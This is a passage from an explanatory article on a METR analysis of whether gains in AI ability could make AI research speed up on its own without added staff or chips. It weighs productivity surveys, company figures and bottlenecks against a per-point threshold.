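Cunningham, of METR, which measures AI abilities, and eight co-authors tried to avoid these unknowns by asking how much a better AI model speeds up research in practice, rather than modelling every input. Their test is whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of people and chips stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This is a weaker condition than the infinities of Solomonoff and Yudkowsky, because it may hold for a while and then fail.

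Cunningham and colleagues measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a rescaled version of Ho and colleagues' scale. On their rough figures, AI companies have been tripling their research effort every year, which has cut the compute needed for a given ability by two-thirds a year. Each year's saving is equivalent to about seven ECI points. If the companies stopped adding people and chips, a seven-point gain in AI ability would have to triple the effective research effort to keep up this pace. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15 per cent more research effort for each point.

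They then estimated how much each point actually raises productivity. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI sped up engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of roughly 9 per cent per point. At that rate, seven points raise research effort by about 85 per cent in a year instead of 200 per cent, and progress would slow down without new people and chips.

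The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026 found gains between 1.4 and 2 times, also self-reported. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains come to only 2 to 4 per cent per point. Such reports deserve suspicion because AI tools slowed experienced programmers down in a controlled METR experiment in 2025.

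But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, each would have brought a 19 per cent gain, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues believe the return is rising, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency matters less here than it seems to. A fit in which extra compute adds little to ability gives a high rate of efficiency gains, but it also means that each gain adds fewer points. When both numbers come from the same data, the two effects largely cancel. Replacing only the threefold yearly saving with Ho and colleagues' sixfold one would lower the threshold to just over 9 per cent, almost exactly the estimated return, but this would be a mistake because it ignores the second effect.

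The other signs of acceleration come mostly from the companies themselves. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It also says that Claude Mythos Preview, its leading model in April 2026, chose the next step in AI research better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for its 2025 models. OpenAI says that the share of its research compute running AI coders grew a hundredfold in six months. These figures all measure activity or single steps, and more code can reflect either more progress or longer programs. Mythos Preview's results in Anthropic's published tests were also uneven. It did better than people who had up to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but had low success rates on complicated debugging.

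Uneven abilities could make progress come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI can improve only one. Even if AI made that one free, the total cost would fall only by half. Some improvements also have a ceiling. If a program already uses half of what a chip can do, it can run at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where a computer can check the result quickly, so algorithms might improve rapidly for a while without a similar improvement in broader abilities. In that case, AI companies could see a rapid acceleration in their own measurements with little effect on the rest of the economy.

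In practice the number of chips isn't fixed, because better AI earns more money and attracts more investment, which pays for more chips. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year. This feedback loop is slower than the one in which AI improves software, because it depends on factories, power stations and planning approval. In the United States, local opposition helped to stop at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.
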